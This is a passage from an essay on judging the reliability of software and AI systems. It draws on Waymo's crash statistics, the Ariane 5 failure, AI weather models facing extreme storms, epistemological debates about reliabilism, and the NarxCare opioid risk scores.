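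Littlewood and Strigini slightly overstate the case when they conclude that an observer must believe in the million-hour system at the outset to believe in it at the end. Someone who thinks that a program will either fail almost at once or last almost forever can learn a good deal from 1,000 hours without a failure, because they all but rule out the first possibility. An observer who thinks there is a real chance that the program has no faults is in this position, but needs grounds for that belief from outside the test.

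A developer's good reputation doesn't provide much of the missing confidence either. If a company has used the same method on n projects and all of them met their reliability target, a similar calculation with a flat prior gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. After ten successes, the next product still has a one in 12 chance of falling short. Few companies could show that their earlier products met such targets anyway, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave.

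### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good test of this arithmetic because people applied it to them both before and after the cars came into wide use. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, and American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

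The cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95 per cent confidence that their fatality rate was no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This distance comes from the rule of three, which here divides 3 by the rate per mile, 1.09 × 10^(−8). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

Kalra and Paddock also considered cars that sometimes kill people. If the cars' fatality rate were about the same as that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Cars that were 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Cars that were only 5 per cent safer would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could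 not establish safety by test driving alone, and called for other methods to supplement it.

Ten years later, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven nearly as far as the lowest of these estimates. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In an announcement on 24 September 2026, Waymo compared its crashes over those miles with those of human drivers.

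The comparison uses police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where the taxis operate. It covers passenger vehicles on the same types of road, except freeways. Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because police never hear about roughly a third of them. Waymo counts every crash involving one of its moving cars, no matter who was to blame.

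The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The 95 per cent intervals come from the standard exact method for counts of rare events, with the human rate taken as known. This simplification hardly affects the intervals, because the human rate is based on billions of miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
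|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large, but the comparison, which Waymo produced itself, calls for caution. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, notes that companies must report crashes but not mileage, so the distances come from Waymo's voluntary disclosures. Waymo does publish its data for others to check, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. None of these problems seems large enough to explain a reduction of about 80 per cent.

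The record is less conclusive for the rarest outcomes. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles required. Waymo also leaves out freeways because it has driven too little on them. Head-on crashes that set off an airbag are too few to judge, with nine recorded and 13 expected.

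Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it had none in either city. It drove 67 million miles in Los Angeles, so the rule of three puts its rate below 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove 8.6 million miles, which only puts its rate below 0.35 per million, and the human rate there is 0.22. At that rate, human drivers would cover the same distance without a serious crash about 15 per cent of the time.

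Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles may be far too high for Waymo, because it applies to cars that are only 20 per cent safer than human drivers, and a bigger difference takes fewer miles to detect. If Waymo's fatality rate were 80 per cent below the national human rate, an exact calculation gives a better than 80 per cent chance of demonstrating an improvement within about 580 million miles. Quartz (2026) reported a total of over 220 million miles up to March 2026, so the fleet added some 50 million in the following three months. At that pace it would reach 580 million in about a year and a half.

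But a total like this combines many versions of the software. If Waymo followed Littlewood's advice and restarted the count after each change, its current version would have a much shorter record. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly combine versions, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that it assesses each release separately before using it. The combined record is good evidence about the company's cars on average over several years, but weaker evidence about the latest update, for which the public depends on Waymo's own assessment.

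### Failures that share a cause

All of these calculations treat each mile or each message as a separate trial. That assumption fit Waymo's cars poorly on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), nearly a third of the city lost electricity and traffic lights went dark across major routes. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped mid-journey across the city, and videos showed several in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

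The cars could handle dark traffic lights by treating them as four-way stops, and Waymo says they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and sent the cars back to their depots in stages.

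A simple example shows how a safeguard can work for years and then fail like this. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, and each has a one in 100 chance of needing help in any given minute. On average, ten cars need help at once. If the cars need help independently of one another, more than 30 will need it in fewer than one minute in ten million, so a staff of 30 looks ample. But if a blackout raises each car's chance to one in ten, about 100 cars will need help in the same minute, and most will have to wait.

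The robotaxis also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that someone might have to move particular cars before others could leave. It suggests that this may be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system.

These failures were correlated, so the day's 7,000 crossings amounted to one test of how the fleet copes with a city-wide blackout, not 7,000 independent tests. Millions of earlier miles on days when the lights worked, and crossings in smaller power cuts when the staff could keep up with the requests, provided hardly any evidence about how it would cope. The crash comparison is also of little use for judging such a day, since a car that stops and blocks a street is counted only if there is a collision.

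An average failure rate can mislead when failures come together, as the messaging service shows. At a billion messages a day, a failure rate of one in ten million could mean 100 misdirected messages every day. The same long-run rate could also mean none for 27 years and then a million in a single day, after some event that affects every server. In that case, the developers could run three billion tests on an ordinary day with no chance of seeing a failure, and the rule of three would falsely reassure them. The consequences also differ, because a support team that can handle 100 complaints a day cannot handle a million.

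A weakness shared by every car can at least be fixed with one update. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported three days later that the company would change the software in all its cars, giving them information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. If an update were faulty, the same process would deliver the fault to every car.

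Engineers have long tried to avoid shared faults by having different teams write software for the same job. In a typical arrangement, three teams' programs run together and the system follows the majority. If each program fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail on the same run only about three times in 10^12 runs. Butler and Finelli show that a system running once a second would then have a failure probability of about 10^(−8) per hour, using components that testers can assess. Without independence, the hourly failure probability could be anywhere between zero and about one in 100.

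Experiments have not supported the assumption that versions fail independently. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give another, which would apply even if the teams had nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is probably hard, and the other versions are more likely to fail on it too. Using several versions still improves reliability in these experiments, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

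A clean record also cannot establish that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about three times in 10^10 hours. If two versions actually failed together once in ten million hours, more than 300 times as often, testers could run the system for 100 years and still have about a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure. To rule out a joint failure rate that high with 95 per cent confidence, they would need 30 million hours without a joint failure, or about 3,400 years.

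## Over which situations must the accuracy hold?

The calculations about long records assume that the tests match the situations of real use. But people can describe those situations in many ways, and the accuracy figure depends on the description. Suppose a supermarket's scanner reads 99.9 per cent of dry barcodes correctly but only 60 per cent of wet ones, and one barcode in 100 is wet. Its overall accuracy is 99.5 per cent. When a cashier picks up a wet bag of frozen peas, the next scan has a 99.5 per cent chance of success if we describe it only as the scan of a barcode, but a 60 per cent chance if we describe it as the scan of a wet barcode.

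Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem. They usually discuss it as an objection to process reliabilism, but it applies just as much to the broad-accuracy standard, because "accurate across many varied situations" has no definite meaning until someone says which situations count.

### One judgement, many processes

In Conee and Feldman's example, Smith has good eyesight and knows her trees. One sunny afternoon she looks out of a window, sees a maple and concludes that there is one near the house. Her belief is clearly justified, so a process reliabilist has to say that a reliable process produced it. But the process can be described in several ways, and these differ in reliability. Smith formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She also judged that a maple was near from an experience typical of maple leaves, which is much more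 reliable than sight in general. And she identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people are generally bad at. This last description is also true, because a window pane is a solid obstruction, though a transparent one.

Feldman had already argued, in a passage that Alston quotes, that a theory can describe processes too narrowly or too broadly. If it describes them very narrowly, some will have only one instance. A process whose single result is true then counts as perfectly reliable, and every lucky guess counts as a justified belief. If it describes them very broadly, for example as "inferring", then careful and careless reasoning count as equally justified.

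Alston's account of reliability as a tendency resolves the first worry, since a process can have a tendency even if it runs only once. But testers still have to estimate reliability from actual cases. A test of 1,000 barcodes will include only about ten wet ones, so its estimate is least precise for wet barcodes, where accuracy matters most to the cashier. If the scanner reads six of the ten correctly, the 95 per cent interval for its accuracy on wet barcodes runs from 26 to 88 per cent.

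Conee and Feldman require a principled solution. Someone who says that "the suitable type of horse" wins races, but identifies that type after each race by looking at the winner, has explained nothing. Similarly, a reliabilist cannot choose whichever description gives the right verdict about Smith.

Alston's solution is that psychology determines which process is relevant. He holds that whenever someone forms a belief, a mental habit produces it from only some features of the experience, and that this habit is the relevant process. Smith's habit might respond to the shape of the leaves but not to the size of the tree or the roughness of its bark. The description of the process omits the day of the week because the day plays no part in the habit.

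Conee and Feldman object that several habits are at work in the same event. One leads from this exact leaf shape to the belief "maple", a broader one from a range of similar shapes to "maple", and a still broader one from many shapes to "maple", "oak" or "elm". They compare this to a pot of water boiling at sea level, which is an instance of water boiling at sea-level pressure, of water boiling at some pressure, and of a liquid boiling. All three descriptions are physically real, and physics gives no basis for choosing one.

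Choosing the narrowest habit would at least give one answer, and Alston leans that way for most perception, but it can make a poorly reasoned belief count as well justified. Suppose Smith and Jones both identify an elm from the tiny notches on the edge of a leaf. Smith knows what elm leaves look like, while Jones counts 54 notches, divides by six and gets nine, which he believes is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves that look exactly like this, the step from that look to the belief "elm" never fails for either man, so on the narrowest description Jones's belief is as well justified as Smith's.

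Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". This is a serious problem for a general theory of justification, which must pick out the relevant process for every belief. A supermarket has an easier task because it knows what the scanner is for. It can decide which conditions matter and ask the manufacturer for separate figures for wet and dry barcodes. It can't treat a single accuracy figure as a property of the scanner alone, because accuracy also depends on those conditions.

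### Measuring accuracy over similar cases

In 2023 the philosopher Stefan Buijsman used AI systems to argue that reliability should be local. He imagined someone who cannot see a photograph and simply believes a program that reports a dog in it. Such a program is very unreliable over all possible inputs, because many possible grids of coloured dots are nonsense, such as pure static, and the program will usually label them as some object anyway. Buijsman also cited mistakes about realistic pictures from a 2019 study by Alcorn and colleagues, in which a program recognised vehicles in their usual positions but misclassified 97 per cent of possible poses. It labelled a scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute and an overturned school bus as a snowplough.

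Buijsman thought that people can form justified beliefs by relying on AI systems, as long as they use each system on the kind of input it handles well. If so, justification does not require reliability over all possible inputs.

His examples of realistic pictures are now out of date. In one of them, a program labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana. That photograph comes from a collection that Hendrycks and colleagues chose because a standard program got them wrong. Programs of that generation identified about 2 per cent of the collection correctly. By 2022 Google's CoCa model identified about 90 per cent without having trained on it, and today's general-purpose models can usually describe an overturned bus. His point about static still holds, but few people need a program to classify static correctly. For realistic photographs, the gap between local and global reliability is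 now much smaller.

Buijsman's positive proposal doesn't depend on those examples. He would restrict the range of situations in two ways. First, the situations must be relevant to the content of the belief. If a program reports a hammer, the relevant cases are those in which it reports a hammer or should have, so its accuracy on teapots doesn't matter. Second, the inputs must be similar to the actual one, with only plausible changes. For a face, that could include a slightly different nose but not a third eye.

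The range of situations must also be reasonably large, and it must not be chosen just because the process succeeds there. Otherwise, a pupil who adds numbers instead of multiplying them could claim to be reliable for 2 × 2. Finally, the process must not succeed by accident. An AI system can meet this condition if its training prepared it for cases like the one at hand.

Buijsman applies this to programs that classify faces as male or female. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru found that such programs were about 99 per cent accurate for white men but as low as 65 per cent accurate for the worst-served group. On his proposal, a user could be justified in believing the program about a white man's face but not about a black woman's. That seems right, and an average over all "normal" faces would hide the difference in accuracy.

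Someone has to decide which inputs count as similar. Buijsman suggests a mathematical measure of distance between inputs, but there are many to choose from. If the measure compares photographs pixel by pixel, a picture of a bus is very close to a copy with a few changed pixels and very far from a picture of the same bus turned round. A person would group all three together. With the face programs, people could have sorted the test photographs by age, hairstyle or lighting and never noticed the problem. Researchers looked at where the errors fell and learned that sex and skin colour were the similarities that mattered.

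This comes close to breaking Buijsman's rule against choosing the range of situations by where the system succeeds. Testers can avoid this circularity by using one set of cases to find which features affect the errors, and a fresh set, grouped by those features, to measure accuracy within each group, though they may still miss a feature that matters.

The user is in a worse position than the testers. Someone who reads only "this image contains a dog" cannot tell whether the image resembles the ones on which the program does well. Buijsman cites experiments in which a program predicted house prices better than people did for the types of house it had trained on, and worse for other types. Users who didn't know how such programs work relied on it more for the unfamiliar types. He accepts that relying on a system may be the only rational option for someone who cannot know that it is unreliable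 in the case at hand, though the resulting belief would still be unjustified. Justified trust requires evidence, so it is harder to achieve than local reliability. Somebody has to tell the user the range of cases in which the system is reliable, and the user needs some way to recognise a case outside it.

### When conditions change

A system's accuracy can change even though the system stays the same. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different conditions in use, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the accuracies in each, then

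overall accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …

In the supermarket this gives 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.60, or 99.5 per cent. If a stallholder uses the same scanner at an open-air market on a rainy day, when 30 per cent of the barcodes are wet, its accuracy drops to 88 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no general method for such conversions, but this one works because someone has measured the accuracy in both conditions and no other conditions occur. It would fail if the market also had torn barcodes, because nobody has measured the scanner's accuracy on those.

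The accuracies within each condition can change too. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, fraud-detection programs treated a customer's sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious. Then many honest people started buying it, so the same purchase data was no longer good evidence of fraud. Programs that forecast demand for shops failed at the same time, because people were suddenly buying far more hand gel and face masks.

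A system can earn a high score easily when the range of conditions is narrow, but the score no longer applies once conditions leave that range. Requiring accuracy over a much wider range would give more protection, but taken far enough, this requirement would rule out almost everything useful, including thermometers and human eyesight. In practice, people have to accept a limited range, so they also have to notice when they have left it.

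### The first flight of Ariane 5

The European engineers who built the Ariane 5 rocket did not notice. They reused software that had worked for years on its predecessor, Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the new rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds into its first flight, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, then broke up and exploded. It was carrying four research satellites. The failure went as follows:

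1. Two identical units, one active and one a backup, measured the rocket's movement. Their software included a routine that aligned them before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight. On Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment. On Ariane 5 the routine had no purpose after lift-off, but the engineers left it running.
2. The routine converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The programmers had protected some conversions against values that were too large, but not this one, because on Ariane 4 the value stayed well below the limit.
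3. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast. Some 37 seconds into the flight, the value exceeded the limit and the backup unit shut down. The active unit was running the same software and shut down a fraction of a second later.
4. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
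5. The rocket turned so sharply that the force of the air began to tear it apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

No part had worn out or broken. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, records normal behaviour for the first 36 seconds and then the simultaneous failure of both units. The backup did not help because it had the same fault, and the same flight path exposed it.

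Before the launch, an engineer could truthfully have said that this software had worked on every flight, but all of those flights had followed an Ariane 4 path. Only a description that mentioned the path would have prompted anyone to ask about the new one. The specification for the units did not include Ariane 5's flight path, and nobody had tested them with it. When investigators later ran the software with data from the actual flight, it failed in the same way. A single test of that kind before the launch would have been more informative than any number of further Ariane 4 flights.

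### Storms missing from the training data

Nobody can rerun a rocket programme's history with different experience, but researchers can do something close to that with an AI weather model by removing one kind of weather from its training data and then testing the model on it. Traditional forecasting models calculate the movement of the air from the equations of physics, while AI models learn from past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

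In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran this experiment with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model. A "grey swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Tropical cyclones are rated from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues removed every moment in the 1979–2015 data when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This cut a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained other versions on the full data, and on data missing a random quarter but keeping the strong storms. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, which means a pressure below 970 hectopascals in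 the ERA5 data.

Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles an hour in a single day in 2023, is a typical case. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the versions trained on strong storms reached Category 5, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first, and the storm's pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days. An emergency planner relying on that version would have prepared for a Category 3 storm, with no sign that anything was wrong. Removing a random quarter of the training data did no harm, so the missing strong storms explain the failure.

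All three versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather, both globally and across the tropics. They were also about equally good at predicting the paths of the Category 5 storms and at forecasting Category 1 and 2 storms. Someone choosing between them by average score would have had no reason to avoid the one that could not forecast a severe hurricane.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions on data that left out strong storms from just one ocean, and these did much better. The version with no strong storms from the western Pacific still forecast that every Category 5 storm tested there would intensify, and it did about as well as the version with full data on three of the 13. It had learned from strong storms in other oceans. The version without any strong tropical storms had trained on plenty of storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but they didn't help. Those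 storms draw their energy from a different source, and their winds follow a different pattern.

It takes a meteorologist to judge which storms are similar, because what mattered here was whether the same physical process drove them. A strong Atlantic storm was useful preparation for a strong Pacific storm thousands of miles away, while a northern storm with the same central pressure was not. Location and central pressure are plausible measures of similarity, but either would have misled a tester.

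The experiment used one fairly old model, which Sun and colleagues chose partly because it was cheap to train 25 times. They expected the result to hold for newer models that learn in the same way, but had not tested any.

Learning from other places has since worked for rain too. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a later study of the 2024 Dubai flood, when about twice as much rain fell as the models' training data contained for the region. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast the rain up to eight days ahead, probably because similar downpours had occurred elsewhere. Chan and Kwok report in *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* (2025) that global AI models also did well on two of the four extreme rainstorms that hit Hong Kong within eight days in 2025, including in forecasts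 made a week ahead.

### Record-breaking weather

A single storm may be unusual in many ways, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied heat, cold and wind records across all land outside Antarctica. They divided this land into about 244,000 cells and, for each cell and calendar month, found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. A single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

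Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast. Across all weather, the AI models were generally more accurate, except that Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the physics-based forecast beat all three at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit cap on the forecasts, near the most extreme value in the training data. They found the same pattern in 2018.

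By October 2026 this conclusion was in dispute. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that the comparison was unfair. The AI models in Zhang's study issue one forecast each and are trained to minimise the average squared error, which pushes them towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C. The best forecast by squared error is 39°C, which is below the record even though there is an even chance of breaking it. A single run of a physics-based model simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can predict 42°C.

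Newer AI models avoid this problem by producing many forecasts, each a possible outcome, as physics-based systems have long done. Wessel and colleagues tested two of these models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022 and compared them with ECMWF's set of 50 physics-based forecasts. They also tested the physics-based set with a standard statistical correction, which is closer to what weather services use. The table shows how often a record was hotter than every forecast in the set, at lead times from 12 hours to five days. It also shows how much better each system predicted records three days ahead, measured by a standard score for probabilities.

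| System | Records hotter than every forecast | Improvement over uncorrected physics |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | – |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

After correction, the physics-based forecasts missed about as few records as the AI models did. This means much of the original gap arose because the uncorrected physics-based forecasts were too cool and covered too narrow a range. The AI models still gave better probabilities.

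The ranking also depends on which weather data the forecasts are checked against. The table treats ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather as the truth. That estimate contains 795,818 record-breaking cases in 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. The two AI models had no consistent advantage when checked against ERA5. They had an advantage again when checked against 5,778 weather stations, though about half of the record temperatures at those stations were still hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62 to 63 per cent that were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based set.

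Zhang and colleagues had expected models that issue many forecasts to struggle similarly with records. For heat, the newer results are strong evidence against that. They don't show that AI models can forecast weather unlike anything in their training data, as Wessel and colleagues acknowledge. Weather that breaks a local record is often not that unusual elsewhere. A January day warm enough to break London's record would be unremarkable in Seville, and a model trained on global data has trained on Seville's weather too. The experiment with the missing storms was a harder test because it removed strong storms everywhere from the training data.

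Newer models have also improved on cyclones, but not in every respect. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues examined 178 cyclones. For 2025 they could compare path forecasts for 41 storms, and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts on about 90 per cent of them. But FGN still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, which the physics-based forecasts predicted more accurately. Even a good average for paths can hide poor forecasts for some kinds of storm. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but did poorly on the rare storms that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

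These results support Buijsman's view that reliability depends on the content of the belief as well as the input. A model's forecast of a storm's path can deserve more trust than its forecast of the same storm's wind speed. A coastal town could reasonably use FGN to decide which districts to evacuate, and the physics-based forecast to judge whether the shelters will withstand the wind.

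## Can one grave error outweigh thousands of correct results?

An accuracy figure gives every error the same weight. Suppose a face-recognition program gets 99,999 photographs right and one wrong. Its accuracy is 99.999 per cent whether the mistake delayed a traveller at a ticket barrier or put an innocent man on trial for murder.

Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity underlies computational reliabilism, objected in a 2020 talk that reliabilists overlook this difference. Durán, who reports the talk and replies to it, quotes him as saying that an agent's success "needs to be balanced with the severity of the errors". Humphreys was concerned with "statistically insignificant but serious errors", which are too rare to change the accuracy figure. He argued that even one such error is a reason to stop calling a system reliable, however many correct results the system produces. He gave no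 rule for deciding which errors are serious, and Durán assumes that experts in each field can recognise them.

The objection matters more as people rely more on the system alone. Durán gives the example of forensic experts who use face recognition to place suspects at a crime scene. DNA evidence can expose a false match, but without it or other good evidence, the false match may decide the case.

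### What one error can reveal

One error can sometimes refute a claim about reliability on statistical grounds alone. Suppose the makers of the face program say that it names an innocent person at most once in a million searches, but it names one within the first 10,000. If their claim were true, the chance of such an early error would be only about 1 per cent. The claim is therefore probably false, even though the program is still at least as accurate as anyone would expect a witness to be. If the makers had claimed only one such error in 5,000 searches, an error within the first 10,000 would not be surprising.

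Humphreys's rule is much stricter than this, because it applies whatever failure rate the makers claimed. Any system that can fail gravely will eventually fail that way if people use it enough. One that fails once in ten million uses will almost certainly have failed by its billionth use. Under Humphreys's rule, people should then stop calling it, or any identical copy, reliable. By that standard, almost all widely used systems are unreliable, and so is human eyesight.

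Durán makes a similar counter-charge, asking whether Humphreys is demanding certainty and suspecting that he expects more than any theory of knowledge can provide. He argues that rare, serious errors are a problem for every account of why people should believe algorithms, not only for reliabilism. For instance, someone who trusts a program after reading its code may have missed a grave fault. The charge is fair against the view that one serious error always defeats a claim to reliability, but much weaker against the view that success must be balanced against severity, because a balance allows for some serious errors.

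### Durán's reply

Durán nevertheless accepts that Humphreys has found a real problem, and proposes conditions, which depend on the error's cause, under which people can keep their confidence in a system after a serious error. Some errors are random, such as a miscalculation that occurs on one run but not the next. Durán compares such an error to one wrong guess by a student who understands the mathematics, and calls it "epistemic bad luck".

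He proposes running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions to find out whether an error was bad luck. If the same grave error recurs, it is very unlikely to be chance, and people should look for a systematic fault.

An error that recurs on a rerun is strong evidence of a systematic fault, but a clean rerun does little to show that the error was bad luck. If a fault causes an error on one run in ten, a single rerun has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and it takes 29 reruns to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Durán counts race conditions, in which a result depends on the exact timing of events, among the sources of random error. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine had a race condition that caused a failure only if the operator edited the settings quickly. As Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner recounted in 1993, the machine gave a patient in Texas a massive overdose in March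 1986. Engineers spent a day trying to reproduce the failure and could not, so the clinic put the machine back into use. Within a week of its return it overdosed another patient, and both men died.

Truly random errors also count against a system if they are too frequent. For example, an airbag that fails at random one time in 50 is unsafe.

One of the paper's reviewers raised another difficulty: a rerun may be impossible or irrational, as with Ariane 5, whose first failure destroyed the rocket. Investigators later reran the software and confirmed that the fault was systematic. So a rerun can help explain a disaster, but it comes too late to prevent the first one. Durán agrees that Ariane 5 needs different treatment and classes it with the systematic errors.

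Durán traces systematic errors to the reliability indicators, the grounds on which people had judged the system reliable. An indicator may hold only under certain conditions. For example, a face program may deserve confidence when faces are uncovered but not when people wear surgical masks. He says that users should then suspend their judgement, without abandoning it, until the masks come off or someone adapts the program. We treat our own eyes the same way, trusting them to identify a barn on a clear day but not in fog.

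This is the most convincing part of his reply, because it shows that some serious errors that are rare overall are not rare in the conditions that produce them. The Ariane 5 failure looks like a rare exception only if we count it together with the Ariane 4 flights. But users can suspend judgement only if they notice that conditions have changed. A border guard can see a mask, but nobody at the Ariane 5 launch was watching for a number to grow too large.

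An indicator may also be wrong from the start. Durán's example is the program that classified people as criminals using a set of facial measurements as the indicator. For such cases he adds an "anti-defeat clause", which lets people keep using an indicator unless a better one is available to them that would make them stop believing the result. They must then revise their view. In this example, the better indicator would exclude facial features and draw on established theories of crime. Because the replacement may cause new errors, he also requires that no third indicator undermines it.

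How the clause applies depends on what "available" means. Ariane's engineers could have tested the old software on the new flight path but did not. If an indicator is available only once someone has thought of it, the clause excuses people who never looked for problems. If it is available whenever someone could have found it, people need to know how hard to look, and Durán does not say. It would be reasonable to look much harder before launching a rocket than before releasing a photo-sorting app.

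### The dogs' prescriptions

Sometimes no indicator measures what goes wrong. WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes Kathryn, a 32-year-old student in Michigan with endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. In July 2020 she went to hospital in severe pain. On her fourth day there, a staff member mentioned high scores in her chart and told her she would get no more opioid painkillers. The hospital discharged her while she was still in pain. About two weeks later her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a report from NarxCare.

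NarxCare searches US states' prescription records for signs of opioid misuse and gives each patient risk scores. One patient, Kathryn, had two sick dogs whose vets had prescribed opioids and sedatives, and the records list a pet's prescriptions under its owner's name. She concluded that the software had apparently misidentified her as someone collecting drugs from many doctors. The company behind NarxCare told WIRED that it was "very rare" for pets' prescriptions to raise a patient's scores.

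Even if that is true, the number of people affected could be large. According to the 2025 review *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics*, NarxCare could influence more than a billion clinical encounters a year. If pets distorted the scores in one encounter in a million, that would be 1,000 a year.

Durán says the missing indicator would have distinguished between drugs for different individuals. Since nobody can check an indicator they haven't thought of, he wants the wider community, including doctors and researchers, to debate a system's results. Their judgement can override any earlier view of its reliability. He admits that checking every result would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm, so he reserves this scrutiny for critical cases, such as when the program flags a patient as a drug-seeker.

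This might well have helped Kathryn, who would probably have recognised the dogs' medicines if someone had gone through the list of prescriptions with her. But checking the flagged patients can only reveal false alarms, not patients in real danger whom the program rated as safe. Doctors must also feel free to disagree with the program, yet Pozzi (2023) points out in *Automated opioid risk scores* that those who prescribe opioids to flagged patients risk losing their licences, because the authorities may treat them as overprescribers.

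If doctors have to check every flag, the program may still help them decide which patients to look at, but they aren't trusting its flags.

### Four ways of being mostly right

Durán also says that NarxCare was "surely" reliable in all cases other than Kathryn's. To judge that, we need to know what kinds of error it makes. Palermos (2023), in *Dimensional Reliabilism*, points out that producing mostly true beliefs can mean at least four things when a process sorts cases into two groups. For a program that flags patients at risk, they are:

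- **Precision:** the share of flagged patients who are at risk.
- **Negative predictive value:** the share of unflagged patients who are not at risk.
- **Recall:** the share of at-risk patients whom the program flags.
- **Specificity:** the share of patients not at risk whom it leaves unflagged.

A program can do well on one measure of performance and badly on another. Palermos argues that the right measure depends on what someone wants to know. An art collector who wants to buy one genuine Picasso needs a method with high precision. If she wants to buy every Picasso on the market, she needs high recall as well.

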